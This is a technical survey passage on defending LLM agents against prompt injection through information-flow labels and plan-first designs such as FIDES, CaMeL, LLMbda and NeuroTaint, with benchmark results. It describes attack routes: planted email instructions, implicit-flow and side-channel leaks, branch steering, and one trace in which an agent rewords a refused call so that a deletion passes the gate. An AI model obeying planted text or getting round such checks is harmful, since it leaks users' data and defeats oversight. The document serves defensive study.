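In some tasks, the planning model has to use information from untrusted text to choose an action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Dana the order total only if the supplier has confirmed delivery. The variable name alone doesn't show whether the supplier has confirmed. The planning model can call a tool that puts the variable's contents into the context, but the context then becomes untrusted and label creep returns.

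FIDES offers a compromise. The planning model queries the quarantined model about whether the supplier has confirmed delivery, and requires a yes-or-no answer. The program enforces this through constrained decoding, which limits a model's output to a given format. The planning model then reads the answer.

To let a policy treat such answers differently from ordinary text, Costa and colleagues add the type of the data to its label. The types also have an order:

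yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

The first two can carry only a limited number of bits, while free text has no such limit. A policy could allow consequential actions after the planning model has seen an untrusted yes or no, but not after it has seen untrusted free text. The supplier could then falsely claim to have confirmed delivery, and Dana would receive the total when she shouldn't, but the supplier couldn't introduce a new recipient.

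This is a deliberate exception to the rule that untrusted data must not influence a consequential action. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that such exceptions are hard to audit. Someone reviewing a run can't tell whether a yes-or-no value that passed the check was the harmless exception the developer intended or a real leak. Small answers also add up over repeated queries, as in Radware's attack on ChatGPT.

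### What FIDES guarantees

Noninterference is the strongest property that researchers usually aim for in information-flow control. For confidentiality, it means that secrets have no effect on what an attacker can observe. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of all the stored data that differ only in their secrets, written d₁ =ₗ d₂. An agent satisfies noninterference if running it on d₁ and on d₂ always produces the same publicly visible results. The same definition works for integrity, with untrusted data in place of secrets and trusted actions in place of public results.

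FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of tool calls the agent made in one run, and let g be the combined effect of those calls on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

With the tool calls now held fixed, the guarantee covers secrets that the calls copy into public places, but not what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls. An assistant that posts a public notice only when the order total exceeds 500,000 can satisfy explicit secrecy even though the notice reveals that the total is above that amount.

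Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because guaranteeing noninterference would essentially require forbidding any call with publicly visible effects once a tool might have read something secret. Web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, have made the same compromise.

The guarantee also depends on a proof that treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing and network packet size. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. In the attack on Claude described earlier, a link filled the chat box with hidden text, which a system built on that assumption would have labelled T.

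The labels on incoming data must be right as well. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). Its documentation lists two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and three confidentiality labels, public, private and user-identity. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version treats data as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. If the supplier's mail were unlabelled, the trusted-action check would pass and the planning model could read the planted request. The permitted-flow check would still stop the order total from reaching the outsider, provided the developer had labelled the finance folder.

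Other researchers want to build the checks into the agent's programming language. Garby and colleagues designed a small language in which every value carries a label, and proved a form of noninterference for all programs written in it, including those a model generates while the agent is running. The theorem is probabilistic because a model's output varies, and it doesn't cover what an attacker learns from whether a program finishes. Developers can make exceptions by using an explicit operation to raise an integrity label, and a reviewer can find where they did so. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

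In 1976, Denning pointed out another advantage of checking a program before it runs. If a system instead stops programs mid-run for violations, a malicious program could encode a secret in the number of violations it causes, and its owner could read the secret from the record of failed operations. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) has the model write its actions as a program in Haskell, a language with strict rules about which effects a piece of code may have. A type checker rejects programs that break these rules before they run. For information-flow control, the paper reuses an existing Haskell library, which combines such rules with checks during the run.

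### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with one of the benchmark's own attacks, which names the tools available to the agent. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. That is about as good as the defence in which the model picks its tools in advance, against which 20 succeeded. Hiding data was not enough by itself, because the planning model could still open a variable containing planted text.

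With policy checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and disagreed. They rejected some attacks that the benchmark had scored as successful because the policy then blocked the tool call, and others because the policy deliberately allowed the action, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, such as making the agent recommend a particular hotel. Many people would call that a successful prompt injection, but FIDES isn't designed to prevent it, just as it wouldn't prevent a misleading summary for Dana.

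The design should produce this zero if the labels and policies are right, and the test conditions made both much easier to get right. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know where the next attack will appear. The attack was also fixed in advance, and Narisetty and colleagues say that defences of this type have mostly been tested only against fixed attacks. An attacker who knew how FIDES works would gain little from more persuasive wording, and would do better to look for mislabelled data or a tool whose policy was too loose.

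The tested policy required an email to pass only one of the two checks. Either the recipients had to be entitled to read the contents and the message had to contain no untrusted link, or the call had to come from a trusted context. In the Dana case, even the basic agent could have sent the honest email under this rule, because Dana may read everything in it. The leak would still have failed both checks. But the rule would also let a planted request make the assistant email Dana in the user's name, perhaps asking her to approve a false invoice, as long as the message revealed nothing she wasn't allowed to see.

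The checks considerably reduce utility. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Model | Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
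| GPT-4o | FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1 | Basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1 | Basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1 | FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

The second row for each model shows the effect of label creep. In the Slack setting, the basic agent with GPT-4o went from completing nearly all the tasks to a fifth of them. FIDES recovered part of the loss in every setting except travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context and the basic agent had lost little.

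Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent that also had the checks, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a model better at reasoning. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES completed about 34 points fewer with GPT-4o and 23 fewer with o1. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3 points with o1, but this was with FIDES's checks turned off.

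Better models may close some of this gap. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the integrity of the context, and o1 did so less. But the policy also limits how many tasks FIDES can complete. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent reads, and found that they do in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. If FIDES completed none of these tasks but all the rest, it would score 95% in the office setting, 90% in travel, 56.2% in banking and 57.1% in Slack. With o1, it had already reached that score in banking and nearly reached it in Slack.

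In a typical banking failure, the user asked the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the check blocked the payment, as the researchers intended. Constrained answers might allow some of these tasks to succeed, but the tests didn't include such answers. The planning model could learn through a yes-or-no question that the file contains a bill, but the amount and account number would still come from the file.

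## Where labels lose track inside the model

A conventional program moves data in steps that another program can track. If one line computes an order's tax from its total, the tracker can detect that the line reads the total and writes the tax. It then gives the tax the total's label and leaves every other label unchanged.

A language model has no such steps for the tracker to follow. When the office assistant writes that a delivery will arrive on Friday, it computes each word from everything in its context, including the order total if it has opened the finance folder. The total almost certainly shifts the probabilities of those words slightly, because changing any earlier token usually does. The tracker has to determine whether the effect was large enough to matter. In this case it probably wasn't, but the text alone doesn't show that.

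One response is to give every output the labels of everything the model read, as FIDES does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem and treats this rule as the only safe assumption for now. The rule never misses an influence, but it often gives an output labels from data that didn't affect it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 pairs of a piece of data inserted into a prompt and a sensitive operation that might receive it through the model's answer. The data reached the operation in 110 pairs, so labelling everything would have been wrong about the other 243. The pairs come from ordinary applications that call a model, so the share may differ for agents.

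The alternative is to guess which inputs mattered and drop the labels of the rest. This blocks fewer useful actions, but a wrong guess removes a label that the check before the tool call relies on, and an attacker can search for text that causes wrong guesses.

### Content that the model rewords

The simplest way to guess whether an output contains labeled data is to compare the two texts. If an order total is 482,150 and that figure appears in an outgoing email, the tracker flags the email as containing the total. But the assistant might write "a little over 480,000", which is nearly as useful to a competitor and shares no long run of characters with the original.

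In an example from Cai and colleagues, hidden text on a web page gets a research agent to work a confidential patient note into its report in polished language. The report mentions the patient's cancer and treatment without copying a sentence from the note, so a search for copied text finds nothing.

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that compares texts in this way. The gate stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of whatever the agent reads, along with file paths and short exact values. When a tool call would cross a protected boundary, the gate checks the data-carrying parts of the call against these records. No language model takes part in the decision, so the gate doesn't follow planted instructions to allow a call.

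In one scenario, the user wanted a mailbox cleaned up and allowed permanent deletion only if a standing approval existed, and a memory file contained a forged claim that one did. The gate refused a call because of where its data came from, but the agent rewrote the arguments and a later call to the deletion tool went through. The tool was simulated, so no mail was lost. This is a single trace, but a model whose call fails will often try a different version, so a refusal may itself cause the rewording that defeats the gate's comparison.

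The same gate also refused eight calls across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of these refusals to legitimate reuse of file contents and two to files that merely shared a name. The eighth correctly applied the configured rule. They counted refusals, not failed tasks, so some of the agents may still have finished their work. An earlier version also refused calls because the agent's description of a command repeated something the agent had just read. Checking only the fields that transmit data removed four such refusals.

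A looser comparison would catch more rewording, but it would also match more legitimate reuse. The email to Dana, for example, contains the order total and probably some phrases from the supplier's message, so it could match the same records as the leak. Even when the comparison correctly identifies the source of a text, the developer still has to decide where that text may be sent.

Tracking origins can still be more useful than looking for data that seems sensitive. Zhang and colleagues also ran agents without the gate. In four scenarios involving credentials, the agents stopped or removed the sensitive part. In another, the value looked like a harmless checksum, a string used to verify a file, and agents on both test platforms sent it. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the disguise may not be the only reason they sent it.

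### Influence that leaves no content behind

Comparing the model's output with its input text can miss some influence. Suppose the supplier's message leads the assistant to put the order total in a calendar event that outsiders can read. The event contains the total but none of the supplier's words, because the message affected only the choice of tool. This is an implicit flow, in which data influences a decision without being copied into the result.

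Cai and colleagues define such an influence by the comparison used earlier to tell injection from other causes. The influence is present if, with neutral text in place of the untrusted text, the agent wouldn't make the call or would make it with different arguments. In their example, a poisoned search result makes an agent send its research to an outside server. The server's address appears in both the search result and the call, so a check on that argument could catch the attack, although they describe it as one that leaves no data in the call. The calendar case is harder because an attacker doesn't have to supply an address.

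Conventional trackers handle implicit flows with a label for the current point in the program. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's written plan before it runs, uses the standard rule. If a plan contains a condition p, every step that depends on it runs under the label

pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p)

where pc is the label in force before the condition and λ(p) is the label of the data in the condition. If a plan tells the agent to email Dana only when the supplier has confirmed delivery, the email step becomes untrusted, even if the email itself contains nothing from the supplier.

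This works because the condition is written in the plan. When a model reads the supplier's message and decides what to do, the condition exists only in its internal calculations, and a tracker has nothing to attach the label to. To be safe, the tracker has to assume that every output depends on a condition involving the whole context, which again means labelling everything.

### Leaks through a step that never runs

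Implicit flows are easy to miss even when every condition is visible. Garby and colleagues describe a classic example, which J. S. Fenton published in 1974, and found the same flaw in CaMeL's tracker. Here is a version with the order total, which is secret:

1. Set *small* to yes and *large* to yes. Both are public.
2. If the total is above 500,000, set *small* to no.
3. If *small* is yes, set *large* to no.
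4. If *large* is yes, post a public notice.

Suppose the tracker raises a variable's label only when a step changes that variable under a secret condition.

| | Total above 500,000 | Total 500,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Runs: *small* becomes no, and secret | Doesn't run: *small* stays yes, and public |
| Step 3 | Doesn't run: *large* stays yes, and public | Runs under a public condition: *large* becomes no, and stays public |
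| Step 4 | Posts the notice | Posts nothing |

The variable *large* ends up recording whether the total is above 500,000, but its label is public in both cases. The tracker labelled each change correctly but did not account for the information carried by the changes that didn't happen.

One remedy is to stop a program that tries to change something public while acting on a secret condition. If the total is large, the program above would then stop at step 2. Garby and colleagues built this rule into LLMbda, the small programming language mentioned earlier, to protect the conversation with the model, which a program can change by sending a message. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. Then, if a secret value is true, it tells the model to change x to true, and finally it asks for x. LLMbda's interpreter blocks the second message because the conversation is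 public and the condition is secret.

Stopping reveals something too, because the program finishes for small totals but not for large ones. The theorem that Garby and colleagues prove allows for this. Consider two starting points that differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see. Let μ and ν give the probability of each outcome the observer can see from the first and second starting points. Each may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that some single set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, satisfies

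μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every visible outcome q

If the program always finishes, μ and ν must be identical, so the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the difference between them has a limit:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (share of unfinished runs under μ + share under ν)

For example, if 2% of runs fail to finish from one starting point and none fail from the other, the two sets of visible probabilities can differ by at most one percentage point on this measure. This limit applies to a single run, so an attacker may learn a little more each time if software outside the tracker keeps restarting the program.

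The proof doesn't depend on how the model uses its input. LLMbda labels a conversation with the join of the labels on everything the program has sent to it, and gives every reply, including any code in it, the same label. This covers paraphrase and hidden decisions, but a reply gets the full label even if it used only part of the input. A program can regain some precision by limiting what the model reads. It can copy a conversation, clear the copy, and ask about the supplier's message there, so that the main conversation keeps its original label.

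Garby and colleagues also checked the proof by computer. The theorems concern the same interpreter that calls the model, which rules out the common problem of proving a design correct and then implementing it incorrectly.

### Why ignoring decisions is riskier with language models

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover what someone could learn from the agent's choice of calls. Garby and colleagues argue that the guarantee is weakest in settings like theirs, where data and control are interchangeable. In their setting, a program can treat code as a value, and a model's reply can become code that runs next.

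Suppose an agent runs code that a model has written. The code could check whether the order total is above 500,000, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 250,000 or 750,000, and so on. Twenty such checks are enough to identify any whole number below a million. The code could then assemble the total from the answers, using only digits already written in the program. A tracker that follows only copied data would label this number public because no step copied the total. Such a leak can be exact and take a fraction of a second.

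In Garby and colleagues' AgentDojo results, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. To interpret this, they grouped the attacks by what would have stopped them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs tools or files that a plan for the user's task would never include, so making the plan before reading outside text generally stops it without any labels. The other 47 combinations, which account for 423 of the attacks, including both successes, are a better test of the labels.

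In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model had marked the contents as trustworthy in advance, because it couldn't have done the task otherwise. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to make such exceptions, the attack failed, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

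The proof also depends on the developer labeling incoming data correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. The tests used simulated tools written in the same language, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include real external tools.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

Every labelling scheme relies on some person or program to assign the first labels. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specified this step. They expect deployments to fail here, where the person or program must decide, for example, which part of a message or which other agent to trust.

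The user can cause such an error by pasting the supplier's message into the chat and asking the assistant to summarise it for Dana. The chat box is labelled "trusted", so the planted request is trusted as much as the user's own words. In FIDES, only the permitted-flow check would then protect the order total.

A missing label can do the same if it defaults to trusted, as in the released version of FIDES. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer, but the assistant would then refuse more work until the developer had labelled every source. That may be why a developer would choose to trust unlabelled data by default.

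Even a careful developer may give a single label to text from several sources. For example, a colleague's reply often quotes the outside message it answers. If the reply is labelled by its sender, the quoted text becomes trusted, but if the quotation makes the whole reply untrusted, the assistant can't act on what the colleague wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling web text by the site it came from and loosening restrictions on material with a verified signature. A signature identifies who issued a document, but that person may have copied part of it from someone else.

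Text can also contain a claim that an action is authorized. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a memory file stated that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. Their gate accepts approvals only from the operator's settings or the program that runs the agent, so the file did not change the agent's permissions. No tools had been approved in advance, and the gate refused the refund. If a setting had allowed the refund tool in general, however, this check would have passed, leaving only the gate's comparison of texts.

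### Labels that software ignores

A correct label protects data only if software enforces it. Microsoft 365 lets organisations mark emails as confidential and set rules that keep Copilot from processing them, but in early 2026 Copilot summarised such emails anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug, tracked as CW1226324 and first identified on 21 January, affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. Sent messages can quote incoming ones, so some received mail was probably exposed too. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* likewise reports that Copilot bypassed labels and data-protection rules that were in place.

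Microsoft blamed an unspecified code error in the "Work" tab of Copilot Chat, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the bug on 18 February and said that it had deployed a fix worldwide and that nobody saw data they weren't already authorised to see.

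That statement is plausible, since people normally have access to their own sent mail and drafts. But the organisations had used these labels to control what Copilot could process, as well as which employees could open a message. The labels were attached to the emails, but ordinary software failed to enforce them before the text reached the model. None of the reports describes an attacker or a model that lost track of the labels.

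Even when the labels work as designed, they cover less than a user might expect. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, content excluded from Copilot in certain Office applications stays available to it elsewhere, including in Teams and Copilot Chat. A company that tested its labels only in Word could wrongly conclude that they worked everywhere.

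### Removing what the model didn't need

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for reducing over-labelling without relying entirely on a guess. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method first identifies which messages in the context influenced the model's answer, then has the model answer again with only those messages. The second answer is about as useful as the first, and it can have a less restrictive label because the model read less.

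This could undo the label creep that keeps the assistant from emailing the delivery date to another colleague after it has opened the finance folder. The analysis would probably show that the order total did not affect that email. The model would then rewrite the email without the total, and it could go to anyone on the staff. The email would still count as untrusted, because the delivery date comes from the supplier.

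The second answer protects against a leak if the analysis wrongly marks the total as irrelevant. The model has to write that answer without the total, so the answer is poorer but the model can't copy the total into it.

*RTBAS* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents. It uses two kinds of screener to select which labels to carry forward. One is a language model that picks out relevant earlier data, and the other uses attention, the weights a model computes internally when it combines earlier tokens. RTBAS then removes the data classified as unused, so that a wrong selection doesn't violate the policy. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack that broke the policy, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell by less than 2%. On a separate test of privacy leaks, it did almost as well as an ideal screener that always identifies the relevant data correctly.

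FIDES lost far more utility than RTBAS when its checks were on, but the comparison isn't straightforward. Narisetty and colleagues point out that RTBAS can ask the user to approve an action. This lets the agent finish tasks that FIDES would block, but an attacker could deceive the user into approving a harmful action. Narisetty and colleagues also classify RTBAS's handling of implicit flows as partly heuristic. The attacks used to test RTBAS, like those used on FIDES, came from a fixed benchmark.

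Removing text also leaves a small gap in principle, because a screener has to read everything to decide what to keep. An attacker could plant a sentence that leads the screener to remove both an important message and the sentence itself, influencing the result without leaving any text in the context. An attacker can't do much with one such choice, but the choices could add up over many steps.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a different refinement, in which each label estimates how much information an output carries about each input. A policy could then ignore very weak influence. This might help with long documents, but a six-digit order total contains only about 20 bits of information, so a threshold low enough to protect it might bring back most of the over-labelling.

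### Reconstructing the path afterwards

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which looks for all these kinds of influence after an agent has finished. It reads the log of a run and builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and did. For each call to a sensitive tool, it then looks for signs that untrusted text got there:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the untrusted text when the agent read it.
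2. It measures how much wording the text and the call share.
3. It compares their meanings, using a model that turns each into a list of numbers and checks how similar the lists are.
4. It repeats the comparison with small chunks of the text, in case the planted part is a single paragraph in a long page.
5. If none of these finds anything, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the text had been neutral.

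The last step addresses implicit flows, but it relies on a model's prediction rather than repeating the whole run. The confidence score is also the model's own estimate.

No existing benchmark recorded whether untrusted text had reached a tool call, so Cai and colleagues built one, TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive call, and in the other half it isn't. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES and summarised the results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real flows found):

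F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and the baseline 0.522. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. The table shows the share of flows each system found, grouped by the evidence needed to find them.

| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added marker | 15 | 100% | 60.0% |
| Shared wording | 45 | 100% | 80.0% |
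| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| A match with one part of a long text | 15 | 100% | 40.0% |
| A predicted change in the agent's behaviour | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were flows it could detect only by comparing meaning, where repeated rewording or storage in memory had weakened the resemblance to the original text. The other three were implicit flows. Most false alarms occurred when a call was about the same topic as the untrusted text, or contained information the model could have produced without it.

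The comparison with FIDES is less informative than the scores suggest. The baseline flagged 108 of the 200 real flows and 106 of the 200 scenarios without one, so its alarms were almost unrelated to whether a flow existed. FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it would behave differently. It marks every call as untrusted once untrusted text has entered the context, so within a session it should miss very little and raise many false alarms. In four of the 20 frameworks, the baseline never raised an alarm, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The cause may be a problem with how the researchers connected or adapted it.

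The benchmark may favour NeuroTaint in other ways, since the same people built both. Cai and colleagues fixed the scenarios and their correct answers before comparing the systems, which helps. But they also raised the threshold for similarity of meaning from the usual 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for the scenarios without a real flow, the higher threshold would itself have prevented some false alarms. On two benchmarks built by others, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same, although those benchmarks measure unsafe actions, not whether untrusted text caused them.

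NeuroTaint also found a smaller share of the intended flows when the agent used a stronger model, with recall falling from 93.5% for GPT-4.1 mini to 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Much of this drop is probably harmless, because a stronger model may refuse to make the harmful call, which leaves no flow to find. The benchmark still expects a flow in those cases, so its recall figure mixes attacks that failed with attacks that NeuroTaint missed.

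An audit takes about a quarter of a second per run, but it begins after the agent has acted. In the Dana case, it could show the company that the supplier's message had caused the second email, but by then the outsider would already have the order total. It could also help the company decide which calls need a stricter rule next time. The alarms still need review, because NeuroTaint detects influence whether or not it is harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 alarms, it dismissed all 16 false ones, but also eight of the 187 real flows.

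## Planning before reading untrusted content

No tracker can yet reliably identify which parts of a model's input influenced its output. A developer can avoid part of this problem by having the model choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. FIDES does something similar by hiding tool results in variables. Other designs go further and have the model write the whole plan before the agent opens any email.

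### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the split between a planning model and a quarantined model that FIDES later used. The design assumes that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools, stores their results in variables and passes only the variable names to the planning model.

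Willison made one exception, similar to the constrained answers in FIDES. The controller can pass an answer to the planning model if ordinary code can check it.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's output could also trick the user, perhaps into copying private text and pasting it into a website.

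In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, so text planted in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then puts that address into the email call, and the attacker gets the document even though the assistant followed the steps the user wanted.

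### CaMeL's program for the Dana task

The researchers' solution is CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs the program. For the Dana task, a simplified program might look like this, with DANA standing for the address the user gave:

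```
message = read_mail(sender="supplier", which="latest")

# The attack stops here: the model that reads the message has no tools.
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this message", message)

total = read_finance_folder("current order total")

send_email(recipient=DANA, body=[summary, total])
```

The planning model writes all of this before the assistant reads any mail. The planted request arrives as part of *message*, and the quarantined model reads it when it writes the summary. Even if the request fools the quarantined model, that model can only return text, which the interpreter stores in *summary*. The program sends one email, and nothing in the supplier's message can add another.

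The interpreter also records which values each new value depends on, and tags each value with where its data came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they work more like labels than the capabilities Hardy proposed. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Here, the recipient comes from the user's request and Dana may read everything in the body, so a policy that checks both would allow the email.

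The tags matter more if the user doesn't give Dana's address and says that it is in the supplier's message. The program then needs another line:

```
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Dana's address", message, answer=EmailAddress)
```

The interpreter can check that the answer is an email address, but not that it is Dana's. With the dual-model pattern alone, the assistant would send the order total to whatever address came back. CaMeL's interpreter tracks that *address* depends on an outsider's message, so a policy can block the call or require the user to approve the address.

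CaMeL therefore provides two kinds of protection, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines separately. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent stays within a plan determined only by trusted information. The plan is a program that specifies which tools run, and in what order, for any results the tools might return. The second is the policy check on the data passed to each tool. Both apply to a single agent, and the paper shows that control-flow integrity can fail when one CaMeL agent passes text to another.

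### What an attacker can still change

Untrusted text can still supply some of the values in a fixed plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email.

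As in FIDES, the supplier could still mislead Dana through the summary. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL explicitly excludes harm done only through misleading text.

Untrusted text can also affect which part of the plan runs, for example when Dana gets the total only if the supplier has confirmed delivery. The attacker can choose only among the branches the planning model wrote, but some plans have many.

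*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model never sees the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that didn't run.

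The researchers call the resulting weakness branch steering. A plan for using a website often includes a step that looks for a cookie notice and dismisses it. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the model that reads the screen will return the advertisement's position. The agent then clicks it and lands on the attacker's site, although every step was in the plan.

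Policies are little help here, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried two other checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model confirm the choice. They also developed attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each check, and expect any defence of this kind to work only some of the time.

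### CaMeL's results and costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack using OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. An earlier version of the CaMeL paper gave 67% for CaMeL, and people still quote both 67% and 77%. No attack succeeded within the threat model that CaMeL's designers set. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

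These attacks were fixed in advance, as in the FIDES tests. An attacker who knew how CaMeL worked might look for a plan in which a corrupted value does enough damage.

The policies can reduce utility much more than the overall figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL with four newer models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, without any attacks. It completed 61 of 84 runs with policies off and only 20 with them on. The planning model wrote its program in advance either way, so the policies account for the difference. All 105 of the benchmark's Slack attacks failed with policies on or off, so the test doesn't show how much security the policies added.

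Someone also has to write and maintain these policies. Willison quotes the designers' warning about this burden and about user fatigue, in which people who are asked for approval too often begin to accept every request. He still considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't simply add more AI, though he admits he likes it partly because it builds on his own idea.

The split also improves privacy, because the planning model's provider receives the user's request but none of the tool results. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model running on the user's own computer could do it. In the Dana case, the finance data would then never go to an outside model provider.

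### Leaks through side channels

CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. A side channel reveals data through a program's observable behaviour, even if the program never sends the data. Narisetty and colleagues describe the first as an indirect-dependency leak, in which something visible depends on a private value. For example, if a program opened a public web page once for each item on a private list, the page's owner could count the requests to learn the list's length.

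The second side channel uses errors. An attacker causes an error that stops the program only if private data meets a certain condition. If a later step has a visible effect, the attacker can learn whether the condition held by checking whether that effect occurs. The designers also discuss a timing channel, which their implementation reduces.

These are implicit flows, like the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracker. A fixed plan makes them harder to exploit because the attacker can't add a loop or condition that leaks data and has to find a program that already contains one. But a policy that only checks the data in each call will miss them, since each call can look harmless.

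### Requests that can't be planned in advance

How much a planning model can settle in advance depends on the user's request.

| The user's request | What the plan can fix | What the supplier's message still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the message for Dana and add the order total | Every step and the recipient | The wording of the summary |
| Send Dana the total if the supplier has confirmed delivery | Every step, the recipient and the condition | Whether the email goes out |
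| Reply with the information the supplier wants | A search followed by a reply | What the assistant looks up and sends |
| Do what this email asks | Reading the message | Everything else |

In the last case, the planning model can't write a useful program because the user hasn't named any action. If it read the message before planning, the planted request would influence the plan. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES.

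Researchers disagree about how common such requests are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data determine which actions it takes. Narisetty and colleagues reply that many real tasks require the agent to act on untrusted content, such as reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding an event to the calendar. They call this the deepest open problem in the area.

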